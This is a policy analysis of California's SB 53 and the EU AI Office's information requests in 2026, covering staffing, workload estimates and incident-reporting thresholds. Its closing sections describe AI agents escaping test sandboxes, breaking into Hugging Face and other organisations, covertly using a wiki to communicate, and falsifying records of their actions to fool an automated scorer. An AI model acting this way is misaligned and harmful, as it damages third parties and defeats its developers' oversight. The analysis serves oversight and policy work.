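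A later version of SB 1047 replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have issued guidance, updated which models the law covered and set standards for audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Part of his objection was that regulation should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Reading several developers' filings together over a few years could supply part of the analysis Newsom wanted, but SB 53 created no specialised body to do this.

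On 5 September 2025, six days before the privacy committee's hearing, legislators amended SB 53 to send incident reports to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General. Around the same time, they replaced a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of internal use with a requirement to send confidential summaries to Cal OES. Both changes came shortly before the bill passed.

The floor analysis of the amended bill contains outdated statements by the bill's author and supporters that developers would report to the Attorney General. Cal OES appears as the "Office of Emergency Management" in places in both that analysis and the privacy committee's. The floor analysis gives no reason for choosing Cal OES.

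Legislators also had no estimate of Cal OES's costs. The fiscal comments in the floor analysis came from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, whose *SB 53* (2025) is dated 20 August and covers the July text, which gave Cal OES no part in incident reporting. The comments address the Department of Justice, the Government Operations Agency, the Labor Commissioner and the courts. In March 2026 the administration told Senate staff that the late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the analysis.

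The budget process offered a second chance to examine whether the staff matched the task, but the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review did not schedule a presentation of the SB 53 request at its March hearing. It listed the request among the "non-discussion items", although officials were available for questions. Small requests like this one, for two positions, usually go through in this way. The procedure is less suited to a new field in which nobody has yet established what skills the positions need.

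### The Department of Technology's advice

SB 53 separately requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether the Legislature should change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who has to file. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, for example, those models would fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations until the Legislature changed it.

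The department's budget request describes a wider task that includes technical and risk assessments of how frontier models might affect California and its residents, continuous tracking of federal and international standards, and consultation with researchers, companies and civil society. The single new manager would also be the main contact for Cal OES, the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency. This is the closest the SB 53 budget comes to funding analysis of the whole industry, but it funds only one person, plus $360,000 for extra help in the first year only.

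That manager doesn't receive the filings. Cal OES could pass on incident reports, and a pattern in them might show that a definition needed changing. But SB 53's sharing rule leaves out the internal-use summaries, so the adviser on which models the law should cover may lack the evidence about models that companies use only internally.

### The workload of two people

SB 53 defines large frontier developers by thresholds and doesn't list them, so any count is an estimate. We assume that there are eight and that each sends four summaries a year. We also assume that each of the two positions provides 1,750 working hours a year, and that half of the combined 3,500 hours is spent running the channels, protecting the filings, answering questions and writing the annual report. That leaves 1,750 hours for reading and analysis. The other figures in the table are also invented, and the fourth row is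 based on four incident reports in the year.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year | Share of 1,750 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each summary and compare it with the developer's previous one | 32 × 20 hours | 640 | 37% |
| Compare all developers once a quarter | 4 × 60 hours | 240 | 14% |
| Sort reports from the public | 1,000 × 15 minutes | 250 | 14% |
| Analyse developers' incident reports | 4 × 80 hours | 320 | 18% |
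| Total | | 1,450 | 83% |

On these assumptions, two people can handle the workload in an ordinary year. Each additional developer adds 80 hours of reading, so the total would pass 1,750 hours only with the twelfth. Developers that choose to report less often than every three months would add fewer hours.

A surge of incidents would be much harder to handle. Suppose attackers use one technique against four developers, and all four reports arrive in the same week. Analysing them would take 320 hours. Two people working 40-hour weeks would need four weeks, even if they stopped all other work, or eight weeks if one were on leave. In the meantime, attackers could use the same technique against other companies.

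For routine filings, lack of expertise limits the office more than lack of time. If a summary claims that a model used inside the company cannot disable the software that monitors it, a generalist can check whether the claim has changed since the previous quarter and whether other developers make the same one. Judging whether the company's tests could have revealed that ability requires experience of running such tests, which a generalist would not gain from having 60 hours instead of 20. Two well-chosen specialists might cover model evaluation and cybersecurity, but the office would still lack expertise in biology and risk modelling.

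Cal OES cannot demand the evidence behind a summary, which limits how much expertise can help. If a developer sends two pages of conclusions, even an excellent evaluator has little to examine. But a specialist would know what to ask for, and some developers might answer voluntarily. One experienced evaluator would probably help Cal OES more than several additional generalists, at least until there is a surge.

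The $618,000 might also buy some outside help. The request for the AB 979 playbook falls from $717,000 to $463,000 in its second year, and the lower figure is a rough guide to what two positions cost once initial spending ends. If the SB 53 positions cost the same, about $155,000 a year would remain for software and specialists. That would buy just over 500 hours of a specialist's time at an assumed $300 an hour, if none of it went to software. Cal OES would first have to decide whether the law's need-to-know rule allows it to show the summaries to a contractor.

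### What the rest of Cal OES could add

The case for Cal OES starts with its ability to receive reports. Its California State Warning Center already takes calls around the clock about emergencies such as hazardous spills. If a developer had to report an imminent danger to life in the middle of the night, few state offices would be as well prepared to take the call. The center's staff would need some training to recognise a grave AI incident from a brief account, but they know how to record a report and reach the right people quickly.

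Cal OES also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, through which state bodies share information about cyber threats. The center's analysts could help with incidents involving stolen model weights or AI-assisted attacks. The playbook the center is writing under AB 979 should put cybersecurity staff in contact with AI specialists, and the SB 53 staff could use some of those contacts.

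A third resource is the State Threat Assessment System, a network of centers where analysts and police share intelligence on terrorism and other threats. Their work is the closest at Cal OES to linking filings, because they have to decide whether separate confidential reports describe the same threat, often with incomplete information. They already have procedures for protecting what they read.

Cal OES also has some experience with AI risk, because SB 896, a 2024 law, requires it to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to California's critical infrastructure. The staff who do this work start with a power grid or a water system and consider how someone might use AI to damage it, whereas developers' summaries describe the risks from a model's internal use. Staff who saw both could notice that a risk several companies had described would affect a system that Cal OES already considered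 vulnerable. Cal OES can also act on such a finding in ways that the Department of Justice cannot, because it works with the counties and emergency services that would have to prepare.

The office's weakness is that it has no evident experience with frontier models. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review lists nine divisions, of which Homeland Security is the closest fit, and the agency's budget entries mention no staff who evaluate AI models. Threat analysts could help a great deal if thieves stole a model's weights, because a theft leaves traces such as stolen passwords and unusual network traffic. But if a model deceived its own developer during internal use, there might be no intruder to trace, and somebody would have to read the model's outputs and the developer's account of its training to decide whether the deception was real.

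The existing teams also have little time to spare. The Department of Technology's Office of Information Security is one of the Cybersecurity Integration Center's core partners. According to the April agenda of the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the office reported that it lacked the staff both to help write the playbook and to monitor the changing risk from AI. The final budget gave the office $408,000 for temporary help and gave Cal OES separate playbook funding for only two years. The SB 53 positions are permanent, so the two people in them could lose their closest AI colleagues when that funding ends in mid-2028, around the time they have enough filings to study trends.

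### What the 9-1-1 project shows about Cal OES

Cal OES's record on another technical project is another reason for caution. It is replacing California's emergency telephone network, which uses technology from the 1980s, with an internet-based system called Next Generation 9-1-1. When Cal OES first requested money in the 2018-19 budget, it expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million, plus running costs of $40 million. By March 2026, completion had slipped to 2030 and the state had spent $456.6 million. Most of that went on running the service, so the total is not directly comparable with the original estimate.

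The problems became serious when the first 23 of about 450 dispatch centers began moving their voice calls to the new network. After reports of outages and lost or misrouted calls, Cal OES paused the transition in late 2024. A year later it proposed replacing the four-supplier regional design with a statewide one, but had no cost estimate for the new plan.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on the budget, recommended pausing the statewide plan until Cal OES answered basic questions. According to Senate staff, the Analyst's Office said Cal OES had not shown whether the regional networks suffered from systematic technical failures or from poor management and coordination, and had not explained what other options it had considered or how they compared. Senate staff added that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges". The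 final budget provided $141.9 million for the project, with provisions for outside oversight, an independent technical evaluation, an audit and quarterly reports.

The project is weak evidence about cost and delay under SB 53. A telephone network has to carry more than 25 million emergency calls a year through hundreds of sites, while the two reporting channels may need little more than secure forms and a well-protected archive for a few dozen documents. The people who manage telecommunications suppliers are also unlikely to read AI filings. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and Cal OES eventually consulted the 23 dispatch centers and changed a design it thought was failing.

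Two of the criticisms are more relevant. First, the Legislative Analyst wanted to know what had caused the failures, and an analyst of AI incidents must answer the same kind of question when several companies report similar events. Second, there were concerns about Cal OES's candour with the Legislature. Dispatchers and journalists could see that 9-1-1 calls were going astray without relying on official updates. Almost nobody outside Cal OES and the companies will be able to read the SB 53 filings, so legislators will have much less evidence for checking what Cal OES tells them. The 9-1-1 project is weak evidence that Cal OES would misjudge AI risk, but it gives the Legislature a good reason to ask how Cal OES reached its conclusions.

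### The first annual report

Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 sets the same date for the Department of Technology's advice on definitions and the Attorney General's report on whistleblowers. The department's budget request gave its deadline as June 2027, but the administration later called this a typographical error. The department has one new manager for its report, and Cal OES may have two recent recruits for its own. No one is required to combine the three reports.

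The secrecy rules will limit the detail about companies in the Cal OES report, but Cal OES can still describe its own work. It could state how many incidents it reviewed under each part of the definition, how long the reviews took, which specialists it consulted and which questions it could not answer. It could do so even if developers had reported no incidents. Legislators would receive this account at the start of the 2027 budget season, under a new governor, in time to decide whether two positions are enough and which skills the next ones should require.

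## The EU's first requests for information, August 2026

Cal OES has to work with whatever developers choose to send it, but the AI Office has been able to demand documents and answers since 2 August 2026, and it used this power that month. A request for information lets the Office ask several companies the same questions, so the answers should be easier to compare than reports in which each company chooses its own scales.

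### What the Office asked

Until August, the Office depended on companies' goodwill for information. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official complained in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share it. They were slow even to provide the training-data summary that the Act requires, while some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

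Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced the first formal requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered four subjects:

- how the company protects its models and hardware, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access it gives to external evaluators;
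- what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In January, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, leading commercial developers were describing their data only in broad terms, although some open-source providers had completed detailed templates.

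It is less clear how many companies received the safety questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, but did not separate those about safety from those about copyright. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a request to providers in general, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. The two accounts would be consistent if about 30 companies had to answer questions on copyright and a much smaller group had to answer questions on safety.

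Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had left some providers out of even that smaller group because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

### The date and the word "simple"

Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv and Borak both reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. It may come from a LinkedIn post, since 29 August was a Saturday and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that Virkkunen wrote there about the Office's new powers that weekend. Mätzler's date is the best available, since he writes as a representative of providers and it fits the week that Virkkunen described. On 1 September the Commission told the press how many companies had received requests but did not name them.

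There is also some confusion about whether companies had to answer. The document was titled "Simple request for information", and answering a simple request is voluntary under one part of the AI Act. According to the Mondaq commentary, the Office can send either a simple request or a formal decision when it supervises AI systems, such as a chatbot that runs on its provider's own model. A company may ignore the simple request, but it risks a fine if its reply is incorrect or misleading.

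The August requests concerned models, and the rules for models make no such distinction. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. The requests were therefore binding, whatever their title. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen told an MEP in June that requests for information would become mandatory in August.

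The Commission may give companies more chances to reply than the law requires. Euractiv reported that the Commission could send a second request if a company did not answer the first, and that a company that ignored both would risk a fine.

### How a request works

The Office may choose to begin with a structured dialogue. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not specify how long the company has to answer. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

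The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission can send requests without opening formal proceedings, under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If it later wants to impose a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. If the answers are insufficient, it can also run its own tests on the model. A spokesman said in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on developers' statements alone, according to etailment's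 *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider only for the documents it has to keep under the Act, or for other information needed to assess *that provider's* compliance. The Commission can put the same question to eight companies, because each answer helps to check the company that gave it, and Article 91 does not prevent staff from comparing the answers. A question that served only to measure risk across the industry would be harder to justify. Such a question could instead come through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

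Using comparisons as evidence could also make companies less open with the Office. Suppose it fined a company because competitors' answers showed that its safeguards were unusually weak. The implementing act gives the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts access to the Commission's file, under strict conditions, so they might see those answers. The competitors would know this and might answer the next request more guardedly.

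### What makes answers comparable

The Commission has not published the questions, and their usefulness depends on the wording. Every company could say yes if asked whether external evaluators had sufficient access, but asking how many days the evaluators had would give staff answers they could compare in a table. The questions below are illustrations of this more specific kind, not the Office's own.

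| Subject | Question with comparable answers | What staff would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | How many people and automated accounts can copy the complete weights? | Whether the controls on those accounts would stop a skilled attacker |
| External evaluation | How many working days did outside evaluators have before release, and which safeguards were off? | Whether the evaluators had the skill and computing power to find problems |
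| Outside recommendations | Which recommendations did the company reject in the past year, and why? | How serious the rejected ones were |
| Monitoring after release | What share of use does monitoring cover, and how many cases did staff investigate? | How much misuse the monitoring missed |

Answers like these would help the Office find outliers and shared weaknesses. If five companies gave evaluators about 20 days and a sixth gave them three, the Office could start by asking the sixth to explain. Finding a weakness that all the companies shared would be even more important. For example, if none of them monitored what its models did on certain business customers' systems, each might describe this as normal practice, and only someone with all the answers would see that no company was monitoring them.

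Omitting some providers weakens the comparison. The Office's information about these companies comes from meetings, so to complete the table, staff would have to send the companies the same request or extract equivalent answers from meeting notes. Sending the request would be more reliable and would take the Office little effort. But the companies might resent it after months of cooperation, which the Office still needs for everything it does not formally demand.

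A single round also shows only one point in time. The Office could measure change by asking the same questions in the same words every year, while adding new ones as the technology develops.

### The work of reading the answers

Receiving the answers should be easy, because the Office already has a secure platform, EU SEND, for documents about providers' obligations, according to the European Commission. Checking them takes longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight developers answered the safety questions:

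- two people spend three weeks on each developer, reading its answers and checking them against its earlier filings: 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 person-weeks
- two people spend four weeks comparing the eight developers: 8 person-weeks
- two people spend two weeks on follow-up questions to each of four developers: 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 person-weeks

The total is 72 person-weeks, or a little over 14 weeks for a team of five. A unit of about 40 people can manage that, provided it has few emergencies. The comparison is about a ninth of the work, so the Office would save little time by skipping it. There are more copyright answers, but they mostly need lawyers and should not take much of the model evaluators' time.

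On 11 October the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. On 9 November, 11 weeks after the first requests went out, Virkkunen said that the Office was still analysing the answers. The companies had needed some of that time to reply. On the assumptions above, a team of five would not have finished by then either, so the wait alone does not suggest that the Office is overwhelmed.

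### What recipients' lawyers make of the questions

Mätzler's article, published on 2 December, is a rare account from the companies' side. He writes that the request was "not as simple as the title may suggest" and that the Office "has done its homework". He thinks the Office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. He contrasts this with the very cooperative supervision before August.

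This is modest evidence of competence. The Office knew enough about the market to give providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, and the subjects Virkkunen listed are sensible. Asking what happened to evaluators' recommendations, for instance, shows some understanding that a company can invite external evaluators in and then ignore them. But Mätzler is a lawyer, and he is judging how well the Office prepared its legal case. A well-drafted request does not show that the Office could recognise a weak evaluation in the reply. His firm also sells its services as a representative to AI companies, so it benefits if they take the Office seriously.

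Better evidence would have to come from what the Office did with the answers. The answers are confidential, and the Commission appears to have published no analysis of them, even anonymised, by early December 2026.

### The questions about incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said at the end of July that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, and one added that the Commission might "follow up more formally" (Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*).

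Press reports differ on when the Office sent the requests. In mid-October Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because their voluntary disclosures were insufficient. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described an investigation, with requests based on advice from the scientific panel, which had met on 9 October. However, Virkkunen mentioned the same subjects in October as in August, namely security, external evaluation and monitoring. The news in October was probably that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, since cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* noted that the Commission had previously named no companies.

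On Friday 6 November, the Commission seems to have followed up with questions specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen described them to journalists in Lisbon three days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. She said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall view. She added that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

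A count of incidents is about the simplest cross-industry analysis there is, but three months after its powers began, the Office could not produce one from its filings. The companies bear much of the blame, because the Office cannot count incidents they do not report. But the best-known incidents were already public in August, and the Office apparently waited more than ten weeks after its first requests before asking for a tally. Virkkunen also said that other companies had had incidents, yet she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the new questions. The Office may learn more about those two companies from their answers, but not how common such incidents are elsewhere.

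The companies may also dispute what the Office can ask about. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Punto Informatico). On that reading, a company might refuse to describe an escape that it contained in time or that affected only organisations outside Europe. An analyst would want to see those cases too, because they could have the same causes as the ones that reached Europe.

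On 16 November the Office presented something close to an overview of the industry to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. The presentation surveyed technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It may have relied entirely on public information, since the Office could not have shown confidential answers to the Forum.

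## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: who analysed them across companies

The incidents that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about in November became public over the summer. They are a good practical test of cross-industry analysis because several developers disclosed similar events within weeks and much of the evidence is public.

### What happened, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Some of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging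 Face to look for something that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

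KQED pointed out that week that Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers had not disclosed any similar incidents, but that this did not mean none had occurred. Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. Meta soon disclosed a case too. In September an older OpenAI case became public, in which agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They left about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

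| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July; inside the company's live systems from 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI noticed later | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | During tests before the log review | Log review after OpenAI's announcement | 30 July |
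| Meta models, outside businesses | – | – | By 10 August |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company spoke | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from the company's own report, as summarised in Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Official summaries were less careful with dates. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, puts OpenAI's test in late July but also quotes an account that dates the attack to 9 to 13 July.

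### What the cases had in common

The Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three cases began in test environments that the developer wrongly believed had no route to the internet. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their environment to the outside. In Anthropic's cases, an outside evaluator had left internet access open while the instructions told the model that it had none, according to the transcript of the August hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic's models did not break out of anything, as Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at the company, told legislators at the hearing. The three organisations had names very similar to those of the made-up targets in the test.

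OpenAI therefore needed stronger isolation, while Anthropic needed to check its contractor's set-up. But both companies told legislators that they were also improving how they monitored tests, which suggests a shared weakness. None of the developers in these cases seems to have noticed what its models were doing at the time. Hugging Face detected the first attack, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find its own cases, and outside researchers found the wiki.

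The outside evaluator is the most valuable lead for an analyst, because if one testing company set up the environments in several cases, a single mistake could explain incidents at more than one developer. Some accounts connect Irregular, which tests AI models for developers, with more than one of the incidents, but the evidence is thin. Dubach reports that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. That places Irregular in at least one other incident but doesn't establish whose models were involved. Guru did not name the evaluator in Anthropic's cases. It is plausible that the incidents share a tester, but this remains unconfirmed until the developers say who ran each test.

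The test is another possible shared cause. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit specified software flaws. Its creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Guru said Anthropic had checked its logs of "the same exact evaluations". Other developers who run this benchmark need to know that it can provoke such behaviour. The benchmark can't explain everything, however, since Guru said that Anthropic's models believed they were still inside the exercise when they entered real systems.

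### Who investigated

OpenAI led the investigation of its own case. The security company CrowdStrike worked on the intrusion, while METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's 37-page report and the researchers' 91-page report both appeared on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had already been communicating in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

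The independent investigators were Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They describe their resources in unusual detail:

- three investigators, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, after an initial plan for two;
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used;
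- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model for the analysis, which OpenAI provided free of charge.

The investigators took no payment. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings four weeks later. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the answers.

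The investigation had serious limits. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

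The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures". Official investigations may cover these issues. California's Attorney General has announced one and Alabama has opened another, but both concern a single company.

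The investigators had also agreed not to ask whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents, so the people with the best access to evidence studied only one company. Anthropic made the most productive comparison when it used OpenAI's account of events to guide a search of its own logs. Beyond that, journalists, legislative staff and lawyers compared the cases from public statements. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, for example, discussed OpenAI and Anthropic under one heading.

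The METR and Redwood investigation gives a rough idea of the staff time and money a public body would need for such work. If all three investigators were present on all six days, they spent 18 person-days at OpenAI, or 144 hours at eight hours a day. That is nearly twice the 80 hours that the earlier estimate of Cal OES's workload allowed for one incident report, and it excludes preparation and most of the writing. The $400,000 of model access is about 65% of the $618,000 that Cal OES receives each year for SB 53.

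The AI Safety unit in Brussels could easily spare 18 person-days, about half a day for each of its 38 staff. Getting the evidence would be harder. METR says a thorough investigation requires the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The AI Office can demand documents and test models, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to gain access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

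### Did the developers have to report?

Jonathan Snow, who heads the Homeland Security division of Cal OES, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. He did not say which part of the definition he meant. Three of the four parts are fairly easy to rule out, because there are no reports of deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

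The part of the law on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls is harder to dismiss. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out this deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions.

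There are good arguments against counting this as a critical safety incident. The falsifications were small experiments, and in every case the investigators saw, they were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could disagree about whether a scorer is one of the developer's controls, and about whether the tampering shows the increased catastrophic risk that the clause requires. Still, Cal OES gave its view 16 days before this evidence was published. At the same hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, declined to classify the incident legally because the company was still investigating.

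Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the law fairly but does not answer the question about deception. Guru said that one of the models in the Anthropic cases was not a frontier model, so even a wider definition of harm might leave that case out.

The EU rules give a stronger, though not certain, basis for requiring a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, which weakens any claim that the attack infringed fundamental rights. The attack might count as serious harm to property, depending on the cost of the damage. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is a better basis because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

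The main objection is that the AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model that it never released. But about 5% of the 700 agents in the attack, or about 35, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The Act would also cover the attack if, as the Commission official holds, the rules apply once an escaped model affects the EU market.

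The German wiki incident is a weaker case for mandatory reporting because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. The Next Web found no reporting deadline that clearly applied to misbehaviour without damage. OpenAI nevertheless filed a report on the incident with the Commission.

### What the two bodies knew and did

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". He was speaking as a member of Parliament, and officials said OpenAI had told the Commission first. Soares reported on 30 July that a trade association for small technology companies had described Europe's response as "silence". The Office could not yet use its formal powers, and it may have been asking questions in private.

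Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, and that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. His remarks suggest that somebody had read the report critically, but they do not show whether anyone had compared it with reports from other companies.

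Cal OES has placed its SB 53 work in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which by the August hearing had built a secure portal for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Snow said the state knew about the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not from reports required by law. The center had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for deciding which agencies should respond to a serious report.

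Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that OpenAI had not met the threshold. He did not say whether any reports had come in, or how many. The law had applied to developers for seven months, so some of the quarterly internal-use summaries should have been due by then. Cal OES may well have received them, but his answer does not make that clear.

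Snow also made a small cross-company comparison. He told legislators that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases had no human attacker, that the companies had been training or testing the systems internally, and that the harm had reached businesses that knew nothing about the tests. His summary usefully separated the incidents from ordinary cybercrime, but the word "internally" obscured the role of the outside evaluator, which Guru had described earlier in the hearing. Snow had probably prepared his remarks in advance, so the omission is weak evidence about his staff's ability.

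### Missing data or missing staff?

The summer's cases show where difficulties would have arisen in each of the six steps of cross-industry analysis. The assessments below are based on public evidence, and either body may have done more in private.

| Step | AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Partly worked: companies filed reports, but the Office learned of some cases from the press | Portal ready, but Cal OES learned of these cases from public disclosures: missing data |
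| Triage | Worked, at least for the best-known cases | Worked from public information: staff recognised a new kind of incident |
| Common terms | Possible since August, when the Office could require answers to identical questions | Missing data: it cannot require answers |
| Linking | Possible if the Office asks who ran each test; no published result | Missing data on the testers; no evident expertise to compare models' behaviour |
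| Total risk | Missing data on undetected and unreported cases; few specialists | Missing both |
| Acting or publishing | Sent requests for information; published no analysis | Briefed developers; may have nothing to include in its annual report |

The last entry for Cal OES follows from how it reads the threshold for a critical safety incident. If none of the summer's cases meets that threshold, Cal OES could truthfully report no incidents in its first annual report, for a year in which models from at least three developers broke into other organisations' systems.

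A wider definition of a reportable incident would help bring in more reports. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

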